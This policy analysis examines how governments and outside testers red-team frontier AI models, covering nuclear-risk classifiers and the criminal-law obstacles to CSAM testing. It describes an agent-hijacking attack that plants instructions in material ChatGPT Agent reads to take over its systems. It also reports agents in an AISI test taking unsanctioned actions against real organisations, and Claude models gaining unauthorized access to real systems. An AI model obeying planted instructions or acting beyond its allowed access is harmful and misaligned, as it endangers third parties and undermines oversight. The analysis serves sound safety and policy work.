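State custody also has a drawback, because a government may have its own uses for an unfixed flaw, especially one that gives an attacker control of someone else's computer. CAISI immediately reported the two vulnerabilities it found to OpenAI, but the public descriptions of the agreements do not mention a duty to report every flaw.

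### Testing an agent on other people's websites

ChatGPT Agent browses the web, runs code with limited network access, and can connect to outside services such as Google Drive, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Attacking it in a test, as CAISI did, can therefore affect companies that never agreed to the test, a problem that chatbot tests mostly avoid.

CAISI studied the design of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent before its release but attacked the released version. It found that a sophisticated attacker could, under certain circumstances, take over the computer systems available to the agent in a session and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged into. The attack relied on two software flaws that at first looked unexploitable because of other protections. CAISI combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent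 reads, and the combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. CyberScoop, a trade publication, attributes the initial judgment that the flaws were unexploitable to OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI attributes it to CAISI. The difference matters a little because a developer that thinks a flaw is harmless has less reason to fix it quickly.

OpenAI has not published the rules for this test. It does not say whose accounts CAISI used, which websites were off limits or when the testers had to stop. Applied to a web agent, the template from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, would lead to something like this:

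- **Accounts:** testers create their own, fill them with invented data and never use a real customer's.
- **Websites:** testers try impersonation only on sites they run themselves or whose owners have agreed in writing.
- **Stopping:** testers halt once they have shown that they can take control, without exploring what else they could reach.
- **Accidents:** if the agent enters someone else's system, testers stop it, save the logs and tell the owner.

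A government institute probably still needs the website owner's consent. British and American computer-crime laws make exceptions for police and intelligence work, but neither AISI nor CAISI is a police force or an intelligence agency.

The stopping rule conflicts with measuring how reliable an attack is. One success is enough to justify a report, but even ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If five of the ten work, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%, and testers need about 100 attempts to estimate it to within ten percentage points. OpenAI does not say how many attempts its 50% figure is based on. It makes sense to stop on the live product after the first success and repeat the attack on a copy that cannot reach outside websites.

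Testing in simulated settings avoids the problem. NIST reports that in a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and found at least one successful attack on every model. CAISI and AISI helped analyze the data. But CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent relied on ordinary software flaws in that product, so a contest that tested models in simulated scenarios would not have found it.

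Agents tested in a fictional scenario can still act on the real world if they can reach outside the test environment. In one AISI test, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of an invented cybersecurity scenario, according to The News' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents*. Anthropic's agent took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's took two. AISI said some agents had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organisations". The totals do not show which agent was more prone to unsanctioned actions, because the newspaper does not give the number of runs for each, and a few runs may account for most of the actions.

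In this case the agents broke the limits, and an agent may ignore a written list of excluded systems. Testers therefore have to enforce the list in the network itself by blocking every outside address they have not approved. They also need an automatic halt, since an agent can take many steps before a person reading its log notices the first bad one. Outside AISI's tests, Anthropic has reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

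### When another government objects

Voluntary access also depends on politics. On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, offering it only to a set of US organizations.

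The report came two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) wrote that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. The companies did not confirm what they had withheld this time.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the US had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count 17 days of interruption. AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, so a 17-day delay can use up the whole period before a release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take early access for granted. They suggest that it put more effort into work that does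 not depend on early access, such as setting requirements for private British testing firms and studying ways to verify what AI agents do.

### Does voluntary access narrow the test?

Under a voluntary agreement, the developer can decide which version to hand over, how long the test lasts, which safeguards to switch off and which documents to share. An institute, like a private assessor, has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Critics conclude that a developer can steer testers away from its weakest points without refusing anything outright. No public evidence shows that OpenAI or Anthropic did this in 2025, but the institutes have not published what they asked for, so outsiders could not tell if a request had been refused.

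The 2025 work is also the best evidence for the voluntary approach. OpenAI built custom configurations for AISI, and Anthropic gave testers a list of known weaknesses. A law could force a company to hand over a model, but it could hardly make the company's engineers helpful, and a company forced to cooperate might work through its lawyers and supply only the minimum. But this argument applies only to companies that want to cooperate. A legal minimum would matter most for those that don't, and willing companies could still offer more.

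The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee favored legislation in November 2026. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of legal powers to obtain models as one of ten gaps in British AI safety policy. The committee also points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee a company will act when its safety assessment differs from the government's. Access to models alone would not solve that problem, so the committee lists the lack of power to restrict or halt a release as a separate gap.

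The dispute reached ministers in December. On December 5, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Metreweli wanted such testing to become an established requirement, like safety assessments for aircraft and medicines, and to cover models that anyone can download. Metreweli also compared AISI's annual budget of £80 million with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion.

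The next day, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected the idea of a British law requiring independent tests. He argued that most advanced AI comes from the United States and China, so a British law would do little to restrain it and might leave Britain without access to it. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

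Part of Reynolds's argument is strong, since a British law could not have overridden the White House's request in September, and a company caught between the two governments might have released its models later in Britain. But Reynolds was responding more to a case for slowing AI development than to one for testing it. A test of a week or two would delay a release only slightly, and Britain is a large market to give up over so short a delay. Nobody knows how companies would respond, because that would depend on what the law required them to reveal and whether the US government objected.

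For now, the British government wants an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which would include independent verification. It has kept open the option of acting before those negotiations end. The US has also stayed with voluntary measures. In October, the White House and leading AI companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation.

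If Britain legislates, a law that grants only a right of "access" would leave developers with most of the choices they have now. A company could comply by providing the finished product for three days, while keeping every safeguard on and remaining free to ban the testers' accounts. The law would have to cover helpful-only versions, safeguard documents, the length of the test and an exemption from account bans to secure the access AISI had in 2025.

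## Nuclear weapons testing of Claude in a classified setting

Unlike testers of biological risks, testers of nuclear risks have little choice about how much to involve the state, because the government holds the knowledge they need to judge a model's answers. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's Claude models since April 2024. Anthropic says in its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the formal partnership began in February 2024 and that the company runs no nuclear tests of its own.

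The first models tested were Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and believed the tests were the first time anyone had run such an advanced model in a Top Secret environment. The pilot was due to last until February 2025. Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, so at that stage NNSA was partly testing a model the public already had.

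### Secret from the moment it exists

Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. But under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is "restricted data" from the moment it exists, no matter who produced it or how. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that this includes a design a student works out alone from public sources, and they think it may well include a chatbot's answer too.

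This makes it impractical for a private company to test a model's nuclear knowledge alone. Only someone with a security clearance can compare Claude's answers with the classified information. If a tester without a clearance got a correct answer, the tester would have restricted data on an ordinary computer, and so would the developer if it stored the conversation. A contract between them could not waive the Atomic Energy Act.

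Good intentions may not be a complete defense. It is a crime to communicate or receive restricted data with intent to injure the United States, or with "reason to believe" that someone will use it to do so. An honest tester has no such intent, but the second condition is harder to rule out. In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had written from public sources and interviews. The government sued, arguing that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had published together before. A judge temporarily blocked publication. In Zhang and Henderson's reading, the judge inferred the magazine's "reason to believe" from the danger of the information itself. A tester who emailed a working design to a colleague could face the same inference.

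The ruling does not bind other courts, and the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so it is unclear how far the doctrine reaches. Zhang and Henderson still see a high chance that a court would hold a developer liable if its model pieced together nuclear secrets from public sources. The developer's own warnings could count against it, because a company that predicted such risks would struggle to deny that it had reason to believe in them.

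### How information moved between NNSA and Anthropic

NNSA could not show Anthropic classified information about nuclear weapons, and Anthropic did not want to give NNSA its customers' conversations. They agreed that each would share only what the other needed for the next step. Anthropic described most of this exchange in August 2025.

| Step | Who did the work | What the other side received |
|---|---|---|
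| Make Claude available in a secure environment | Anthropic, with Amazon | The model |
| Red-team Claude models for about a year | NNSA staff | High-level metrics and guidance |
| Write a list of nuclear risk indicators | NNSA | The list, and some example prompts |
| Build a classifier and run test prompts through it | Anthropic | The classifier's results |
| Compare the results with the expected labels | NNSA | Feedback, after which the last two steps began again |

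The second step explains much of the secrecy. If NNSA had given Anthropic a list of which of Claude's answers were right, Anthropic could have used it to separate true statements about weapon design from false ones, so the list would have been about as sensitive as the secrets themselves. An overall score reveals much less, but it is also much less useful to the developer than the detailed reports that OpenAI received from the UK AI Security Institute.

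NNSA got around this problem with a list of indicators, which are signs that separate a potentially concerning conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic's staff. To apply the list, the staff needed to recognize a worrying question but did not need to know the correct answer.

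Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier. To test it, they used NNSA's example prompts to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that Anthropic used synthetic prompts instead of real conversations to protect users' privacy.

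### What the test figures imply

The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic did not give the number of prompts of each kind, but the three figures are enough to estimate it. If *c* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then

0.948*c* + (1 − *c*) = 0.962

and *c* is 0.038 ÷ 0.052, or about 73%. Rounding in the published figures means it could be anywhere from 71% to 75%. In a set of 300 prompts, about 220 would have been concerning and 80 benign, and the classifier would have missed 11 of the concerning ones.

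Eighty benign prompts are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags a fraction *q* of benign prompts has a (1 − *q*)^80 chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. That chance is 45% if *q* is 1%, and falls to 5% only when *q* reaches 3.7%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the perfect score is compatible with an actual false-positive rate of up to about 4%. The result is too weak to support Anthropic's suggestion that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

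A false-positive rate of 1% would be a serious problem in practice because so few real conversations are concerning. If one in every 1,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were concerning, then out of 100,000, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 concerning ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. Fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. Every flag in the test was correct, but nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning.

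The detection rate is better established because it rests on more prompts. Accounting only for sampling error, the true rate is between roughly 91% and 97% for prompts like those in the test, but real attackers may write quite different ones. The test prompts were developed from NNSA's examples and the classifier from NNSA's list, so both reflect the same people's idea of a dangerous question. Anthropic also refined the classifier after each round of feedback, and it did not specify whether the published figures come from new prompts or from ones it had already used to make improvements. Reused prompts would overstate the classifier's accuracy.

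Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first reported the 5.2% error as benign conversations that the tool had labeled harmful, then corrected it to harmful conversations labeled benign. The difference matters because a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time and may inconvenience a student, while a miss could leave someone's work on a weapon unnoticed.

### Real conversations and unsuspecting red teamers

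By August 2025, Anthropic was running the classifier experimentally on an undisclosed percentage of Claude traffic. That percentage matters at least as much as the classifier's accuracy, because if the classifier reads one conversation in ten, chosen at random, it will catch fewer than 10% of concerning conversations even at the detection rate from the test.

The classifier soon raised false alarms. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic attributes this to real conversations often falling into gray areas that are hard to capture in synthetic data. A second tool, which summarizes and reviews many flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless because it had more context. This arrangement makes sense for rare events, since the first filter can be sensitive if a second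 check removes most of its false alarms. But the second check can't catch conversations that the first filter missed, because it reviews only flagged ones.

Anthropic judged that the classifier "still performed well" on real traffic but published no figures. Anthropic could count false alarms by reviewing the conversations the classifier flagged. Counting misses would be harder, because somebody would have to read a large sample of unflagged conversations to find the few concerning ones.

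The one success Anthropic described involved some of its own red teamers. They were running routine tests of Claude with deliberately concerning prompts, and nobody had told them that the nuclear classifier was on. The classifier flagged their prompts as potentially harmful.

This incident has one clear advantage over the synthetic test as evidence, because the classifier had to assess prompts that its builders had not written. But the red teamers did not know about the classifier, which made the test easier because they had no reason to disguise their requests. Anthropic did not report how many of their prompts the classifier missed, so the incident provides no detection rate. It shows that the classifier could recognize fairly open requests in live traffic, but not how well it would detect requests from someone trying to evade it.

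The episode also shows why a company might keep red teaming secret from some of its own staff. If Anthropic had excluded its red teamers from monitoring, as NIST's guide allows for network testers, it would have lost its only published example of the classifier catching a real adversarial test. A developer can leave monitoring on and tell only the people who respond to alerts which accounts belong to testers, so that the classifier is still tested and responders can recognize the tests.

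### Was there a real danger to measure?

NNSA's red teaming examined what Claude could do, but the results are secret. The published figures measure how well a classifier sorts questions. A classifier could detect 94.8% of concerning prompts whether or not the model behind it could explain how to build a bomb, so the figures cannot show whether Claude was dangerous.

One reason for doubt is that Anthropic trains Claude mostly on public text and other unclassified material. A model cannot simply recite a secret design that was not in its training data. If NNSA found nothing alarming in 2024, that may be because the models were still weak and lacked the relevant data, in which case the finding would provide little evidence about later models.

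Zhang and Henderson take the danger more seriously, because a person or a model can piece together a secret from public information. Their main example is John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public sources. The government classified his work. They argue that models become more likely to produce restricted data as they approach the general ability of physics undergraduates like Phillips. They also single out AI systems that do scientific research on their own and could use tools to reconstruct secrets. That concern has become more pressing since the 2024 tests. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as better than its predecessors at novel mathematical and scientific reasoning.

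The Phillips case also supports a more skeptical view. Phillips wanted to show that designing a bomb was easy enough that the government should guard plutonium better. A nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to obtain, so a design is not enough for a lone user to build a bomb. Zhang and Henderson end by asking whether restricting information is still the right tool if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets. They suggest that governments may do better to concentrate on later steps.

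This argument is convincing for individuals but less so for governments. A state that already has the material, or the means to make it, could use a capable assistant at many points in a weapons program. It may also have its own computers and could run a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Anthropic's classifier would not screen those conversations. Zhang and Henderson also think the legal problem is greatest for such open models. If restricted data can be extracted from the weights, the weights might be secret from the moment they are created, and nobody can recall them after release.

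The classifier seems to be a worthwhile, inexpensive precaution against a risk that is probably small for most users. The year of red teaming may have been more valuable, because only people who know classified nuclear information can tell when a model is getting close to it.

### The partnership in 2026

That work depends on good relations between a company and the government, and Anthropic's broke down in February 2026. The company refused to drop its ban on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, with six months to phase it out. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was then available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons.

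*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that, according to an NNSA spokesperson, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology. The statement left open whether the red teaming would continue. An order to stop using Claude would not necessarily forbid testing it for danger, but NNSA had tested it by running it on government systems, which could itself count as use.

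Some classified work with Anthropic went ahead despite the dispute. In June, a US official confirmed that an Anthropic model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). This was cybersecurity work, so it is only indirect evidence about the nuclear partnership. The same month, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for the government to vet advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release.

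On June 30, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment, also built with Amazon, that is the first to receive enterprise authorization to process Secret-level restricted data. It will connect NNSA's laboratories and plants and support AI for scientific research. NNSA did not mention red teaming, but a shared system that can lawfully hold restricted data could presumably also hold a model under test and its answers.

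Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, reported in July that Anthropic was hiring its own analysts to work on nuclear, chemical and biological harm. But the company's public reporting now covers nuclear risk in less detail. The Opus 4.5 card had a short section on it, under a threshold that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The thresholds in the Mythos 5.1 card are for chemical and biological weapons only, and its table of contents has no nuclear heading.

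Other developers can choose to copy the approach. Anthropic promised in 2025 to share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. They would still need NNSA's help to check and update it. OpenAI agreed in 2026 to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network, but running a model there does not test whether it reveals nuclear secrets.

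### What stays secret, and from whom

In the biological tests, the developer could read the dangerous answers, though the public could not. In the nuclear tests, Anthropic receives only high-level metrics and guidance, so it has to decide whether to release a model without seeing the main evidence about its nuclear risk. It publishes none of the evaluation results, so outsiders cannot learn whether Claude ever produced restricted data, whether newer models did worse than older ones, or whether NNSA has ever advised against a release. They also cannot learn how many people tested the models, for how long, or what happened to the transcripts.

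Much of this has to stay secret. A hostile government would learn which model to try even from a bare statement that one had crossed a risk threshold. But publishing the hours spent, the models tested and whether NNSA finished before each release would reveal nothing about weapon design. Anthropic could also publish the share of traffic the classifier scans and the share of its flags that were false, since neither depends on a government secret.

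Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy, and to tell developers how to test for them. They argue that private conversations with officials may be enough for a handful of large companies, but that smaller developers will reach the same capabilities later and need an established way to request a test. A company that plans to release a model's weights has to have the model tested before the release.

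## Testing for child sexual abuse material under criminal law

Almost nobody may lawfully hold child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even with a developer's permission, so testers rely on indirect evidence. NNSA, by contrast, could test Claude on nuclear secrets because the government may lawfully hold them. Britain has passed a law that could let some testers test for CSAM directly, and the United States is still debating one.

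A developer can run a legal risk by testing whether a model is unsafe, but also by releasing an unsafe model without testing it. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) warns that supplying a generative model can expose developers, researchers and company representatives to criminal liability for what users make with it.

### Testing without making an image

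The usual indirect test checks whether a model has the separate abilities it would have to combine to produce this material. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports the reasoning of Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, that a model able to depict both children and adult nudity can probably produce illegal images. Testers can lawfully check for each ability. If they find both, the developer can try to remove one, for example by filtering the training data.

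Filtering training data may not be enough. A team that includes Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, studied this with a harmless substitute. After the team automatically removed about 94% of the training data for one concept, such as images of children, the model could still combine that concept with another to show a child wearing glasses. These preliminary results suggest that a developer can't assume a model has lost an ability just because most of the relevant pictures were removed.

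The indirect test also reveals little about a finished product, whose safety depends on how often its safeguards fail. A developer could disconnect the image generator and test only the filter that screens users' requests, so that no image is produced. But this would not test any filter that checks finished images, or catch cases in which the model produces something illegal that the user did not clearly ask for.

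For more direct testing, American testers depend on others. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the country's reporting system for this material, was the only group with federal authorization to handle it when Mithani wrote in September 2025. When one of Thorn's models isn't working as expected, Thorn's engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and review the material. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, said the organization would do more red teaming itself if it knew which parts were legally risky.

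In 2024 several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, committed to Thorn's Safety by Design principles, which include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Few of them discuss how they do it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mithani that in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material, but the company has not described their methods. Companies may be withholding these details because describing a test could amount to admitting a crime.

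### What sections 111 and 112 allow

AI-generated abuse images are illegal in Britain, as photographs of abuse are. The law allows some defenses, including that making an image was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A tester could argue that testing a model prevents crime, but might have to do so while being prosecuted. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, concluded in the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (November 12, 2025) that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test for such images. It also said that without testing, developers cannot identify when safeguards fail or verify that a fix works.

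The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* addresses this problem in two sections, both in force since June 29, 2026. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorized testers a defense to certain offenses. The purpose of the testing must be either to investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or to test whether the technology can be used that way. The first purpose would fit an investigator examining a suspicious program, and the second a developer testing an ordinary commercial model.

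The regulations may attach conditions to an authorization and let ministers vary, suspend or withdraw it. They may provide for fees to recover the government's costs. They may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable with a fine.

Section 112 lists the offenses to which the defense can apply. For England and Wales, they include making, distributing and possessing indecent images of children, and possessing a manual on abusing them. Including distribution matters in practice because a tester who is unsure about an output needs to be able to show it to someone else. Ministers can amend the list by further regulations.

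An earlier version of the bill covered only tests for CSAM. In *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to another member of the House of Lords, Hanson (2025) explained that the government had widened the power to cover extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. The power also now covers other forms of child sexual abuse, such as advice on grooming, so it could apply to a chatbot that only writes text.

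The defense would also protect testers from the new offense in section 72 of the Act, which bans making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "child sexual abuse image-generator". The maximum sentence is five years, and the offense was not yet in force in August 2026. It has its own defenses for crime prevention, the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator Ofcom, but none specifically for AI testers. A developer that removed an image model's refusals for a test would have to consider whether it had adapted the model into a banned generator. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says ministers could use the testing power to let relevant organizations possess generators for an appropriate purpose.

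### Why ministers hold the details

Parliament approved the principle and left nearly everything else to ministers. The Home Office memorandum gives two main reasons. First, AI changes quickly, so the rules for testing it safely will have to change too. Second, the list of suitable testers will change, and slow approval of new ones could leave a period when nobody can test.

Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, partly because the regulations would create a defense to serious crimes, but Parliament does not have to approve individual authorizations. The Home Office considers the choice of testers and conditions "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". The system would therefore resemble an ordinary red-teaming agreement, except that the government would set the terms and could use criminal law to enforce them. Section 111 does not require ministers to publish the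 names of authorized testers or their results.

The regulations would cover the whole United Kingdom, although criminal law in Scotland and Northern Ireland is largely a matter for their own governments. Ministers in London must consult those governments on matters within their powers but don't need their consent. The policing minister, Jones (2026), argued in *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to a Scottish Parliament committee, that separate regimes could produce different safeguards and leave testers unsure of the law. Jones described the defense as "narrow and voluntary".

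The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) lists AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and gets them removed, as candidates for authorization. The memorandum adds that ministers could authorize officials in the Home Office or another department. They could presumably also authorize the AI Security Institute, which the Act does not exempt by name.

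The government also promised to set up a group of experts in AI and child safety to help design safeguards for sensitive data, prevent leaks of illegal content and support the researchers' wellbeing. OpenAI's published contract excerpts contain no such rules for dangerous outputs. The hard questions are whether a person has to look at each image, how soon the tester must destroy it, and what evidence remains if someone disputes the result.

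As of early December 2026, ministers do not appear to have made the regulations or authorized anyone, though the government has not made a clear statement either way. The Act says that they "may" make regulations and sets no deadline. Until they do both, section 111 provides no defense, and someone who runs a direct test has no more legal protection than before the Act passed.

### The law in the United States

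Federal law bans producing and knowingly possessing CSAM, and has no exception for testing AI models. Lawfare explains that the First Amendment protects purely virtual images, which show no real child, unless they are obscene. Sexually explicit images of children almost always are obscene, and a separate federal statute, section 1466A of the criminal code, covers such images even if the child does not exist.

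*Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) examines these constitutional limits in detail. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, has become the main advocate of legal protection for testers. *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (Pfefferkorn, 2024), a short summary of the paper, notes that the Constitution does not protect faked pornographic images of real teenagers. Testers can't know in advance whether a model will produce a fictional person or someone recognizable, so they would learn which law applied only after the image existed.

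In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man accused of privately possessing obscene AI-generated images, because the Supreme Court has long protected the private possession of obscene material at home. Charges of producing and distributing the images remained, and the government appealed. Even if the ruling stands, it concerns possession at home, not in a company's office. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* argues that a commercial AI platform makes images and delivers them to users, which is much closer to production and distribution than to private possession. British law has no equivalent protection for virtual images. In *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, Gullon-Scott (2026) examines how far the two countries' laws have diverged.

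Federal law has a narrow defense to possession for people who end up with fewer than three images and promptly destroy them or report them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. The defense may help someone who comes across an image by accident, but it was not written for planned tests and does not apply to production.

Online services must also report apparent child pornography offenses to NCMEC once they know of them. xAI acknowledged this duty in a letter from its executive Fernández (2026) to Senator Chuck Grassley. Since 2024, services have had to preserve the material in a report for a year. A developer whose test produced an illegal image might therefore have to report itself and keep the evidence. Pfefferkorn predicted that platforms would report all AI-generated material, including constitutionally protected images, and so overload a system that already received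 more than 30 million reports a year.

By August 2025, 45 states also had laws against AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM. Arkansas and some other states exempt adversarial testing, but a state exemption can't protect anyone from federal prosecution.

### Pfefferkorn's case for a safe harbor

Calls for a safe harbor predate the current scandals. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) is mainly about companies promising not to punish researchers, but it also recommends that governments give clear guidelines for red teaming illegal content and protect that work where appropriate. Pfefferkorn argued for a safe harbor specifically for CSAM testing in research published with colleagues at Stanford in July 2025.

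The argument is that the present law restrains the people trying to make models safer but not offenders, who ignore it and attack models however they like. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that those trying to make models safer work "with one hand tied behind their backs". Tens of millions of people use the major companies' models every day, so even a rare failure could produce many images.

Pfefferkorn's preferred remedy is a short, narrow act of Congress. An executive order or a public letter from the Justice Department would be quicker, but a later administration could withdraw either one. The department set a precedent in 2022, when it adopted a policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. A company could also negotiate privately with the department, which might work for a few large developers but not for everyone who needs to test a model. A private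 promise also seems like weak protection against a prosecution that might come years after the test.

The proposal received more attention in January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualized images of real people on a large scale, including illegal images of children. Some countries banned Grok. In a New York Times article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, Pfefferkorn argued that the law does not properly distinguish well-intentioned testers from malicious users, and that this frightens companies away from rigorous testing. Newser reports that Pfefferkorn called for immediate congressional hearings and a legal safe harbor.

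Pfefferkorn said in PBS NewsHour's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that the "one easy solution" in the newspaper's headline might not be so easy. Grok is also an awkward example. Pixel Envy agrees that the policy needs to change but doubts that xAI wants a safer model, and a safe harbor helps only companies that want to find their models' failures and fear prosecution.

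Congress mainly tried to increase liability in response to the scandal. The Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would strengthen accountability for AI-enabled sexual exploitation, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker June 2026* (2026) shows that a House bill to ban AI-produced child pornography had not moved beyond its introduction by June. The closest thing to a precedent for testers is the *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, also passed by the Senate, which would limit the liability of companies that store CSAM for law enforcement agencies. The Senate is evidently willing to protect companies that handle the material for a specific public purpose, but no federal safe harbor for testing seems to have become law by early December 2026.

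### OpenAI's proposal and its conflict with red teaming

In *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (April 2026), OpenAI asks states to legally protect good-faith efforts to detect and report child exploitation, preserve evidence, and conduct "safety research and red-teaming". It also asks for clear federal protections for good-faith red teaming that involves images, in cooperation with the Justice Department.

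The plan does not specify who would qualify, where testers would keep the images or when they would destroy them. It also says a safe harbor should not shield "negligent, reckless, or unlawful conduct". Excluding negligence makes sense, but excluding unlawful conduct is a problem if making the image is itself unlawful. A statute would need to state exactly which offenses the protection covers, as section 112 does in Britain.

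Another OpenAI recommendation could make testing riskier. OpenAI wants states to make clear that deliberately prompting a model for CSAM is a criminal attempt, even if the safeguards block the request. It adds that such laws can support action against offenders who "repeatedly test safeguards", which red teamers also do. If a state adopted the attempt rule without the safe harbor, a tester could be prosecuted even if the safeguards blocked every request and the model produced no image.

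A court might find that an honest tester hoped the model would refuse and so lacked the necessary intent. But good red teamers try hard to make the model comply, and a prosecutor could use their notes to prove it. The two recommendations, a tougher criminal law and an exemption for AI companies, therefore need to pass together. OpenAI's plan includes both, but state legislatures can pass one without the other, and the tougher law is easier to explain to voters.

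### One planned test in three settings

Suppose a company is about to release an image generator and hires an outside firm to measure how often its safeguards fail. The testers plan to send 3,000 requests for illegal images because, if the safeguards block them all, the testers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about one in 1,000.

| | Britain without authorization | Britain with authorization, once regulations exist | United States |
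|---|---|---|---|
| Send the requests | Risk of an attempt charge | Lawful within the conditions | Risk of an attempt charge |
| The model makes an image | Probably a crime | The testers have a defense | Probably a crime, depending on the image |
| Show it to another expert | Risk of a distribution charge | Lawful if the conditions allow it | Risk of a distribution charge |
| Keep it as evidence | Risk of a possession charge | As long as the conditions allow | Risk of a possession charge, though an online service may have to report and preserve it |
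| Measure the failure rate | No | Yes | No |

Testers can't solve the problem by being careful. If the safeguards fail once in every 1,000 requests, and each request is independent, the test has a 95% chance of producing at least one illegal image. It has about a 58% chance of producing three or more, which would take the testers beyond the narrow federal defense even if a court applied it to a planned test. They could stop at the first failure, but they would already have the image and only a rough idea of the failure rate.

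Even with a British authorization, an American developer could still be subject to US federal law if the model ran on servers in the United States or if staff there reviewed the results. To avoid this, the developer might have to move the whole test to Britain, including the model and everyone who could see the outputs. A small British company could do this more easily than a large American one, but the large American companies have most of the users.

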